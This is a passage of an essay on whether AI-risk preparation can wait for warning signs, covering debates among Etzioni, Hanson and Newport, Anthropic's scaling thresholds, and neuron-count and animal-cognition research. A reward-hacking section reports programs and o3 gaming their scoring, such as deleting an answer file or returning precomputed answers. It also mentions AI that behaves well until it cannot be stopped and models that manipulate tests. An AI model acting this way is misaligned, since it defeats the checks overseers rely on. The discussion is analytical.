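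- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does who decides to learn to drive and then works out what to practise.
- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans.
- An assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

All four canaries looked healthy to him. He told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa had no answer. He expected "ample time" after a canary collapsed to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. Until then, he agreed with Ng's Mars comparison. He compared planning for very unlikely disasters to Pascal's wager, since an infinite loss can justify almost anything.

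*Response to Oren Etzioni* argues that if an AI doctor is a warning sign that human-level AI is close, its arrival can't also leave ample time to prepare, unless the preparation is easy. It answers the Pascal objection by pointing out that people buckle their seat belts even though the risk of an accident that day is far smaller than the chance of human-level AI arriving soon. One commenter added that some safety work loses its value if it comes late, such as finding out which of several routes to human-level AI would be easiest to make safe. Another pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had already raised the best score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people.

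Etzioni deserves credit for naming warning signs that other people could check. His conversational sign appeared less than three years later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but there was still no general agreement that the time had come to act. He had chosen his signs by judgement, and a more systematic method might have won more agreement. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose asking many experts which milestones matter and having them draw a shared map of how each leads to others. A milestone that many others depend on could then serve as a warning.

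Hanson argues for waiting without relying on a particular warning sign. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), he expects competing firms to sell AI systems of similar ability that improve gradually, and people to deal with most problems as they appear. For example, if a taxi company's scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the company will soon notice and replace it. Firms and armies already guard against managers who stop answering to their owners, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. He argues that detailed knowledge of a system has usually been the key to controlling it, and that money invested now will pay for more analysis later, when that knowledge exists. He also told AI Impacts that if too many people raise the alarm before the danger is acute, the public may learn to ignore them.

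The taxi company can wait because its failure is easy to see, does little damage and can be reversed. Hanson accepts that waiting would be wrong if a single system could suddenly outstrip all the others, and much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how likely that is. Waiting could still be risky if progress were gradual, since a fault could stay hidden until a system's owners depended on it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* grants some force to another of his comparisons, with people in 1500 trying to plan how to control twentieth-century weapons, but denies that it fits the present situation. By 2026 there were AI systems to study, so Hanson's own emphasis on learning from experience has become a reason to work on them. In *This Time Is Always Different* (Hanson, 2026), he argues that a pause in AI development would teach people little, because they learn about AI mostly by using it.

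The most recent comparison like Ng's Mars one is in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, which the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote after Yudkowsky had promoted his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why anyone expected to clone one, and would laugh if the speaker could only say that genetics was moving fast. Newport will worry about the fences once somebody shows that cloning is close. He thought that coding models of the time struggled to produce more than basic demonstrations, which soon stopped being true.

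A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, the sceptics among them said it would take fifteen years instead of five, and founders of the field warned that it might kill everyone, the researcher argued, people certainly should be giving talks about fences. The reply is persuasive because it makes the dinosaur more likely to exist. Newport's audience laughs because it thinks the chance of a living dinosaur is close to nil, and nobody can say that about a goal that large companies are openly pursuing.

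Newport's essay also gives Yudkowsky some unintended support. Newport believes that ChatGPT's release led many people who worried about AI to switch from asking what would happen if superintelligence came to asking what would happen when it did. They took the release as a sign, and he thinks they were carried away by excitement.

### Reward hacking came early

One of the faults Alexander expected to appear late has a long enough history to test these arguments. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives Stuart Russell's explanation that the fault arises because nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function, or weigh them all correctly. This explanation applies even if the machine is not clever.

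Very simple programs have earned high scores without doing the intended task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, describes a system that repaired software through random variation and selection. It scored each candidate by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, which caused the scoring program to give it and the other candidates perfect scores. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

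The boat only exploited a badly chosen score, but the repair program interfered with the scoring itself, which Alexander thought a dog-level AI would never learn to do. His own essay mentioned a half-remembered program that had done the same, which gave him reason to doubt this. Blind search can find such a trick even when no part of the system understands it.

More capable models still reward hack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. The rate was under 1% in a broader set of software tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 once found the answer the scoring system had already worked out and returned it instead of speeding up the program.

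This record partly supports Hanson, because the fault appeared in weak systems, where it did no harm and researchers could study it. But noticing the fault did not lead to a fix, and o3 still showed it nine years after the boat-racing agent did. Other faults may also give less warning. For example, a system that behaves well only until nobody can stop it has to detect that people are watching, which no boat-racing agent could do.

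### Thresholds that companies have set

Some AI companies now have written plans for responding to warning signs. The plans list dangerous abilities and what should happen when a model acquires them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from September 2023, and its ninth version, from July 2026, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | When a model crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It gives significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use weapons capable of catastrophe |
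| New chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

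None of these thresholds is defined by comparison with animals. A model that could not find its way around an unfamiliar building might still help somebody make a nerve agent. Anthropic already runs filters and access controls to prevent that kind of misuse, although LeCun still ranks AI below a cat. So for at least some dangers, it would be a mistake to wait until a machine matches a rat.

The thresholds are less exact than they look, because Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed one. It also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For automated research, it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. An earlier threshold would give the warning at a lower level of capability.

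Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do when a model passes a threshold. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy such a model only with the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, it announced a rewritten policy that separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations alone (Anthropic, 2026). It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

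Anthropic promises to delay if its model crosses the automated-research threshold, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. But the promise to delay lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

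## Neuron counts and whether the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain

The case for starting early also depends on the premise that brains differ mainly in scale. If human brains also needed new parts, a machine might stay at rat level until someone invented equivalents. The most direct evidence comes from counting neurons, the cells that receive, combine and pass on signals.

### Dissolving a brain to count it

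For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal survey of senior researchers two years earlier. Most thought the number had been settled, but none could name a study that had measured it. Earlier estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, according to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024).

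The older way of counting neurons, stereology, is to cut the brain into thin slices, count the neurons in small samples under a microscope, and use those counts to estimate the total. This works well where neurons are evenly spread, but their density varies greatly across the brain. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that removes this unevenness by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid.

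Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used this method on half of a whale's brain. They cut the cortex, the folded outer layer, into 148 blocks and ground up each block in detergent, which bursts the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. They added a dye that makes every nucleus glow, shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and counted the nuclei in four tiny samples. If a 100-nanolitre sample contains 100 nuclei, a millilitre contains a million and a 50-millilitre flask contains 50 million. To find the share that came from neurons, they added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei for it. If 30% carry the protein, the block had 15 million neurons.

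The method destroys all information about where each neuron was and which others it was connected to. Goriely also points out that not every type of neuron makes NeuN. But other teams have compared the method with careful stereology and found that the results agree.

In 2009 a team that included Herculano-Houzel reported the first count for whole human brains. The brains came from four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died without neurological illness, and averaged 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. About 16 billion of the neurons were in the cortex, which handles much of perception, planning and language. Another 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to thought.

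### Why brain mass misleads

A capybara, the largest living rodent, has a 75-gram brain, and a capuchin monkey has a 52-gram one. But the monkey has more than twice as many neurons in total and about four times as many in the cortex.

In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) compared 41 species from six groups of mammals. In five of the groups, a cortex with more neurons also has larger neurons, including the branches that connect them, so fewer fit in a given volume and the cortex grows much faster than its neuron count. In primates, neurons stay nearly the same size as their number increases.

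Herculano-Houzel expresses the difference as two scaling rules, where M is the mass of the brain and N the number of neurons in it:

rodents: M is proportional to N^1.55

primates: M is proportional to N^1.06

Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain 35 times heavier but a primate's only 11 times heavier. By these rules, a 1.5-kilogram brain would have 12 billion neurons in a rodent and 93 billion in a primate. The four men averaged 86 billion, or 92% of the primate figure. This is why she calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain.

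The table compares six species. The figures for the capuchin, the capybara and the human come from Herculano-Houzel, and most of the rest come from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. Two of the totals are calculated. The gorilla total is based on the finding that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, which Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013) cite in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The elephant total is based on the elephant's ratio of 45 neurons in the cerebellum to each one in the cortex.

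| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | about 29 billion | 8–9 billion (estimate) |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | about 258 billion | 5.6 billion |

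Birds also show that brain mass is a poor guide to neuron count. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, the number of neurons in a macaw's equivalent of the cortex is in the same range as the number in a minke whale's cortex, even though a whole macaw weighs less than the whale's brain. Even within a species, brains of similar mass can have very different numbers of neurons. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* reports that fish raised for a year in crowded tanks had more than twice as many neurons as siblings raised for five months in roomier tanks, although their brains had a similar mass.

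The human brain fits the primate rule well as a whole but less well in its parts. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons for the cortex of a 1.5-kilogram primate brain, but the men had 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations, though the shortfall is about a third. Humans therefore don't have more cortical neurons than expected for a primate brain of that size, so such an excess can't be what makes them unusual. The rodent prediction is also a long extrapolation, since 1.5 kilograms is twenty times the mass of a capybara's brain.

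### Nine brains

Goriely doubts that anybody knows how many neurons a human brain has. He used the published average, spread and range to work out the original counts for four men, which were 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Because there were so few brains, the average for men could plausibly be from 73 to 99 billion. He found only one other study of whole human brains, published by Lent's group in 2013. The group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and counted between 62 and 72 billion neurons, with an average of 67 billion, so all the women had fewer neurons than any of the men.

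He considered several explanations and found none convincing. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their counts up in proportion would raise their average to about 79 billion neurons, but among the five women the heavier brains didn't have more neurons. Age is also a doubtful explanation, because healthy people seem to lose few neurons as they grow old. The two laboratories may have made different errors. He concludes that we don't know the number.

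Lent, whose group had counted the lower figure, defended the higher one in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stresses how hard it is to obtain and study human brains after death. He still thinks the counts improved on the old figure by lowering it about 15%, and he recommends using them with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, who studies cell counting, also replied. According to a blog post on the dispute, Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he agreed that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but thought rough estimates and ranges were still useful.

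Goriely is right about the number. The average of all nine brains is about 76 billion, and nine is still very few. He also warns that people have built scaling laws on such figures, but this criticism matters less for the comparison with other primates. Herculano-Houzel left humans out when she fitted the primate rule, so an error in the human count can't have affected it. For a brain as heavy as the women's average, her rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule predicts about 11 billion. The women had 83% of the primate prediction and six times the rodent prediction, so even the lowest counts look like those of a large primate.

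The number of neurons in the cortex alone is less certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. The highest average comes from stereology on 94 Danes, which Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) describe in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*.

### From neurons to ability

For most of the twentieth century, researchers who wanted to explain human intelligence by brain size had to account for elephants and whales, which have larger brains. They usually did this by comparing each brain with the size expected for an animal of that body weight. Humans come first on this measure, with brains seven or eight times larger than expected for a mammal. But capuchins score much higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

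Herculano-Houzel offers a simpler explanation. A 2007 analysis of non-human primates found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' cognitive ability, and among primates, brain size rises nearly in proportion to the number of neurons. She therefore finds it "tempting to infer" that cognitive ability depends directly on the number of neurons, in primates and other mammals.

Data from primates alone can't test this, because brain mass and neuron number rise together. Comparing primates with rodents helps, since the capuchin has a smaller brain than the capybara but more neurons and, by most accounts, much more flexible behaviour. However, the two animals differ in more than neuron number. DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, list several brain areas that primates have and other mammals seem to lack, including one for guiding the hand by sight.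 Good hands and sharp eyes also make an animal look clever to a human observer.

If neuron number is what matters, most of the distance from rat to human seems to lie between rat and macaque. Walløe and colleagues put the number of neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, at about 20 million in a rat, 2.8 billion in a macaque and about 21 billion in a human. Going from rat to human takes about ten doublings, and seven of them come before the macaque. A chimpanzee has 6 to 7 billion neurons in its cortex by the soup method, so going from chimpanzee to human takes little more than one doubling.

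Nobody knows how much ability is gained when the number of neurons doubles. Herculano-Houzel points out that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, but she doesn't conclude that the two gaps in ability are equal. Because neurons work in combination, she expects ability to rise exponentially with their number, and she allows that there may be thresholds "once critical points of information processing are reached". This would fit the worry that a small increase in size could have large effects. But her theory is hard to refute, because it doesn't specify how steep the curve is or where a threshold would lie, and so it is compatible with almost any gap in ability between two species.

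Differences within a species don't settle the matter either. The Danes had between 14.7 and 32 billion neurons in the neocortex, a more than twofold spread that is nearly as large as the gap between the average chimpanzee and the average human. Some of this is probably measurement error, but all of them were normal people, so having half as many neurons as someone else evidently doesn't put a person's cognition halfway to a chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying a rule about species to individuals, since differences between individuals probably arise in other ways. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence within species equivocal: guppies bred for larger brains do better, laboratory mice with more neurons don't, and in humans the effect is moderate at most. Even among primates, it finds only ambiguous evidence that neuron counts play a leading role.

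One finding favours the view that size was the main obstacle. Judaš and colleagues cite an estimate that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, whatever the species. A gorilla with as many neurons as a human would need about 340 more kilocalories a day, and a large ape that lives on raw plants already spends much of its day eating. They think that meat, and later cooking, helped our ancestors get enough energy for larger brains. On this account, other apes may have failed to evolve larger brains because they lacked food rather than a better brain design.

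### Elephants and whales

The elephant is an obvious difficulty because it has about three times as many neurons as a person. About 98% of them are in the cerebellum, so Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, compare species by their cortical neurons, of which the elephant has about a third as many as a person. They suggest that an elephant needs the extra cerebellar neurons to control its trunk or to communicate by very low-pitched sounds.

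This explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact. In 2009, before anybody had counted an elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel calculated how many an elephant would have under each of her rules. The rodent rule gave 23 billion neurons for the whole brain and 3 billion for the cortex, and the primate rule gave 241 billion and 62 billion. She guessed that elephants would be closer to the rodent rule and have far fewer neurons than humans. She was roughly right about the cortex, but wrong about the whole brain by a factor of about ten. Cortical counts have held up better than total counts, though partly because researchers dropped the total when it failed.

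Stereologists have reported over 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the pilot whale, a large dolphin, which is more than twice the human figure. If this count is correct, either pilot whales have remarkable abilities that nobody has noticed, or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to ability.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the figure is wrong. They counted 3.2 billion cortical neurons in their minke whale, but an earlier stereological study found 12.8 billion in the same species. That study sampled 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. They estimate that the sampled spots were so small that many contained no neurons. The two studies' counts were much closer for the other cells, which are far more common in a whale's cortex and so easier to sample. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict that a pilot whale has about 3 billion cortical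 neurons, based on the rule that whales seem to share with cattle and giraffes.

The critics' objection to the sampling is persuasive, but it rests on half the brain of one minke whale, which is only distantly related to the pilot whale. They also had a theory to defend, since they accept that the stereological figures would contradict the link between neuron number and cognitive ability. Dissolving a pilot whale's brain and counting its neurons could settle the question.

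The whale also gives us reason to doubt that equal neuron counts mean equal computing power. Neurons in a minke whale's cortex have fewer and shorter branches than a giraffe's, which should limit how many signals each one can combine, and they may use much of their energy to keep the brain warm in cold water. *Of mice and men* (2025) argues that the branching of neurons also distinguishes human networks from those of mice.

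### Was the human brain reorganised?

A brain's abilities could depend on how its neurons are arranged, even if it has the expected number of them. DeCasien and colleagues argue that selection enlarged different parts of the brain in different lineages. Primates that are active at night tend to have larger areas for smell, while those active by day tend to have larger areas for vision. Two species can therefore have brains of the same size but different abilities, because different parts grew. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but modern humans have rounder skulls, with more room for the cerebellum and for the parietal region towards the back of the head.

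Some researchers think their field has paid too much attention to the cortex. In great apes and human ancestors, the cerebellum expanded relative to the neocortex three or four times faster than in monkeys and their other close relatives. This fits the neuron counts, since humans and chimpanzees both have fewer neurons in the cortex than the primate trend predicts.

Some apparent reorganisation, however, is a by-product of growth. The cortex makes up over 80% of the human brain by mass and only about 20% of a shrew's, which looks like a change of design. Charvet and Finlay (2018), in *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, show that it needn't be one. The size of a brain part, y, usually depends on the size of the whole brain, x, as follows:

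y = k × x^a

Here k and a are constants for that part. If the exponent a is greater than 1, the part takes up a growing share of the brain as the brain enlarges. With an exponent of 1.2, for example, a brain that doubled in size would have 2.3 times as much of that part. The cortex has an exponent above 1 across mammals, and the human cortex is the size the formula predicts. Some whales have proportionately even more cortex than humans. Charvet and Finlay conclude that when selection enlarges the whole brain, a large cortex results without separate selection for it.

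The longest dispute concerns the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people use to plan and to restrain impulses. In humans it has about 1.3 billion neurons, or 8% of those in the cortex, according to Darwinian Conservatism. It increases faster with brain size than the cortex as a whole does, so any large-brained mammal should have a lot of it. Researchers disagree about whether humans have more than their brain size predicts. Those who compare it with the primary visual cortex tend to find that it is unusually large, but the primary visual cortex is unusually small in humans, which exaggerates the difference. Other comparisons have found no excess, and one recent count found no more prefrontal neurons than expected. Researchers also draw the region's borders in different places and often have data from only a few species. DeCasien and colleagues consider the question unresolved.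 Charvet and Finlay take no side, but observe that any excess is small enough that finding it depends on the method.

Even if the human prefrontal cortex is the expected size, it might work differently from that of other primates. DeCasien and colleagues report that humans differ from chimpanzees, bonobos and macaques in the activity of many genes in the prefrontal cortex, other parts of the cortex, the hypothalamus and the cerebellum. They call these differences only potentially unique to humans because so few species have been compared. Judaš and colleagues describe the subplate, a temporary layer in the fetal brain where incoming nerve fibres stay, sometimes for months, before they connect to the cortex. It is more prominent in humans than in any other animal studied, and they think changes in it helped to shape human language and self-awareness. But nobody has data on the subplate in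 great apes, so it may have been just as prominent in the ancestor we share with them.

Both kinds of change probably happened. Herculano-Houzel accepts that the arrangement of areas matters alongside the number of neurons, and DeCasien and colleagues accept that brain parts mostly grow together. The implications for machines depend on how much of the change came automatically with size. If most of it did, someone who enlarged a simpler system might get much of it without planning to. If selection had to adjust many circuits one by one, engineers might have to find equivalents for those adjustments. The anatomy doesn't yet show how much each kind of change contributed to human ability.

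### Adding neurons to a rat

The evidence supports describing the human brain as a scaled-up monkey brain much better than as a scaled-up rat brain. Under the scaling rule for rodents, a brain with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human has, would weigh 35 kilograms, about four times as much as the heaviest whale brain. Herculano-Houzel thinks such a brain is probably impossible. Primates avoided this problem through an evolutionary change in how their brains develop, which kept neurons small as their number rose. At least one change in design therefore separates rats from people, though it happened long before humans existed.

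*Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) notes that almost all the structures and cell types in a mouse's brain also occur in primates, despite many differences in detail. This makes it less likely that human intelligence needed a wholly new kind of structure or cell, but it doesn't show that more of the existing kinds would have been enough.

Neuron counts can reveal a pattern across species, but evolution never enlarged a brain without changing other traits too. The primates with the most neurons also have longer childhoods, different diets and different circuits, and human children learn from adults who can talk. Any of these could account for part of the difference in ability. There is also no agreed way to convert neurons into units of an artificial network, so engineers can't use neuron counts to work out how large a machine must be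 to match a rat or a person. They can, however, keep a machine's design fixed, make it larger and measure what changes.

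## Animal behaviour and the evolutionary record

Only behaviour shows what an animal can do with the neurons it has. If human brains are scaled-up ape brains, apes should have the same abilities as people to a lesser degree. If humans evolved something new, apes should completely fail at tasks that depend on it.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue for the first possibility. Information capacity is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. The two psychologists think that humans inherit far more of it than other primates, and that language, mathematics, complex tools and insight into other minds all grew out of that difference. Their theory makes three predictions:

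1. Other species will have some success at tasks that supposedly set humans apart.
2. Species will differ measurably in basic learning and memory, even when the material means nothing to any of them.
3. A small increase in capacity can bring a new kind of ability.

### Partial success

Evidence for the first prediction comes from an experiment in which researchers gave a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. Some of the chimpanzees and capuchins learned one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only children mastered the three-stage solution.

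Language follows a similar pattern. One project trained a child and a bonobo from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. Over nine months of testing at age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood more than he produced, and could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water. But he had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simple grammar but requires the listener to keep two foods and a person in mind. A shortage of memory would cause these mistakes, though one bonobo and one child are too few to establish that it did.

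For the second prediction, Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the oddity test. An animal sees three wooden objects and finds food by tipping over the odd one out. No species evolved to sort wooden blocks, so the test measures how quickly an animal learns an arbitrary rule.

| Learner | Trials needed to choose correctly 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| Cats and raccoons | Still guessing after 4,800 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
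| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

The gap between chimpanzees and young children is much larger than the gap between monkeys and chimpanzees. But three-year-olds can talk, and Cantlon and Piantadosi report elsewhere that chimpanzees reason better about sameness once they have a symbol for it. Some of the children's lead may therefore come from knowing words such as "same" and "different".

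Tests of plain memory show smaller gaps between species, and not always in the expected direction. On one recognition test, a pigeon's memory fades about three times as fast as a monkey's, and a monkey's about three times as fast as a person's. In another test, numerals flash on a screen for less than a second and the subject has to touch their positions in order. After a year of practice, chimpanzees did about as well as people with five numerals. With six, the chimpanzees got 65% right and people got 80%.

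### Patterns that need four items

The third prediction matters most for AI because it explains how an increase in an existing capacity could produce a new ability. In the pattern ABAB, for example, the repetition of AB appears only with the fourth item. A learner that can hold only three items in memory could therefore memorise any number of fragments without discovering the rule.

Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate this with a computer model that looks for the shortest instructions that would produce a sequence. For abbabbabb, the instructions could be "write abb three times", and a learner who finds this rule can continue the sequence indefinitely. There is a pattern to find only if the instructions are shorter than the sequence. For short sequences they generally aren't, so even an ideal learner would do best to memorise the sequence. Shorter instructions became possible once the model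 could hold more than four or five items.

They also cite a mathematical result from computer science. To check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, a computer has to count, and longer strings need more memory for the count. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could recognise, and this pattern isn't one of them. A little more memory can therefore make a new class of problems solvable. But every real brain has finite memory, so by this standard rats and people both belong to the fixed-memory class, and people can only handle longer strings. The theorem proves that sharp boundaries can exist, but it doesn't show that one lies between any two species.

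The evidence for a boundary at four items is also weaker than the ABAB example suggests. When tested on remembering which squares an experimenter tapped, baboons scored reliably above chance on sequences of three and four, and people on sequences of up to six. If chimpanzees can remember five numerals, they have passed four. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that comparing relationships takes more capacity than remembering positions, but then the number of items an animal can remember doesn't show where the threshold is. They date children's first four-part rules to ages three to five in one passage and to age eleven in another. They also acknowledge that nobody has a good direct measure of information capacity, which makes the theory hard to refute.

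### One new ability?

Many researchers have looked instead for a single ability that only humans evolved. In linguistics the leading candidate is recursion, which means putting a structure inside another of the same kind, as in "Mary thinks that it is raining". Some linguists believe that one mutation let our ancestors repeatedly join two elements into a new unit, and that this made both grammar and complex thought possible.

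Animal experiments have cast some doubt on this theory. Macaques that learned sequences of symbols could organise new ones hierarchically, as people do, although they needed extra training, and crows did at least as well as macaques. People also have limits, and most struggle to follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding.

Another candidate is relational reasoning, which means comparing one relationship with another, such as seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. Apes usually fail such tests, but chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" can pass them, and children under four also need a word for the relation to pass. A third candidate is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. Apes can reason about what another animal sees or is trying to do. Among children aged three to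 five, the ability to handle several relations at once, measured in tasks that don't involve minds, accounts for 80% of the age-related differences in understanding false beliefs.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that apes entirely lack any of these abilities, but weaker evidence against the idea that apes have simple forms of them, which selection strengthened one at a time in humans. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that this second account could explain anything, since a theorist can add another adaptation for each new skill. That is a good reason to test the simpler theory first, but evolution may still have worked this way.

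The neurologist Richard Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, finds evidence of continuity between monkey and human brains. Rhesus monkeys have many of the elementary operations that people combine when they plan, solve problems or speak, including working memory and the ability to hold back a response. In his account, people have more working memory and are better at abstraction and at linking distant ideas. He associates these advantages with the growth of the very front of the brain, so he gives more weight to one region than Cantlon and Piantadosi do.

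### The case for culture

Others think the main human advantage is that people learn from one another and improve on what they learn. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Children and chimpanzees each solved about 68% of the problems about space, quantity and cause. On problems that involved learning from another individual, communicating or reading intentions, the children solved about 74% and the apes about half as many. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, adopt the study's conclusion that early social skills let a child develop the rest of human cognition.

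If people simply had more general capacity, the children should have led on both kinds of problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi have a possible answer to this. They think social learning is unusually demanding because the learner has to keep up with somebody else's pace. The apes were also at a disadvantage in the social tests because their partner was a human. Still, the study is among the best evidence that the human lead is uneven, at least at that age.

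The puzzle box results also fit the cultural theory. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that the children taught, imitated and shared with one another a great deal, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did not. Perhaps the animals never reached the third stage because nobody helped them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, since the children differed from the animals in both respects. The bonobo is evidence against culture as the whole explanation, because he had much the same training as the child and still didn't keep up.

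Researchers also disagree about whether only humans have cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on the last. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists researchers who have claimed it, or something close to it, for crows, baboons, pigeons, chimpanzees, macaques, bighorn sheep and moose. The evidence in *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* includes local ways of cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching termites that seem to build on older and more widespread techniques. But researchers have to infer this history, because nobody watched the techniques develop.

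An experiment in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* suggests that chimpanzees can improve on a technique but seldom do so unless their current one becomes much less efficient. The researchers trained them to get a token out of a box by a laborious method and then let them watch another chimpanzee use a better one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those who saw the alternative adopted it, and the majority later combined parts of what they had learned.

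Archaeology also supports a role for culture. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska note that *Homo sapiens* appeared 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, but signs of a major cognitive advance date from only about 80,000 years ago. In *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026) studied lines, crosses, dots and other marks on 260 objects from caves in south-western Germany. Their programs could not reliably tell these sequences from the earliest protocuneiform, the accounting signs used in Mesopotamia around 3500 BC, though sequences with similar statistics may have had quite different uses. The information density of the German signs barely changed in 10,000 years, whereas the Mesopotamian signs became noticeably denser within about five centuries. The people who carved the German signs probably had brains much like those of the people who later learned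 to write.

Comparing a chimpanzee with a modern engineer exaggerates what brain evolution achieved in the last few million years, because much of the engineer's advantage comes from other people's discoveries.

### Self-control in 36 species

Comparisons of apes and children involve only a few branches of the primate family. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a broader study, in which Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, food was always in the same place until an experimenter moved it while the animal watched. The animal failed if it searched in the old place. In the other task, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder for food and then faced a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score, while social group size predicted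 little.

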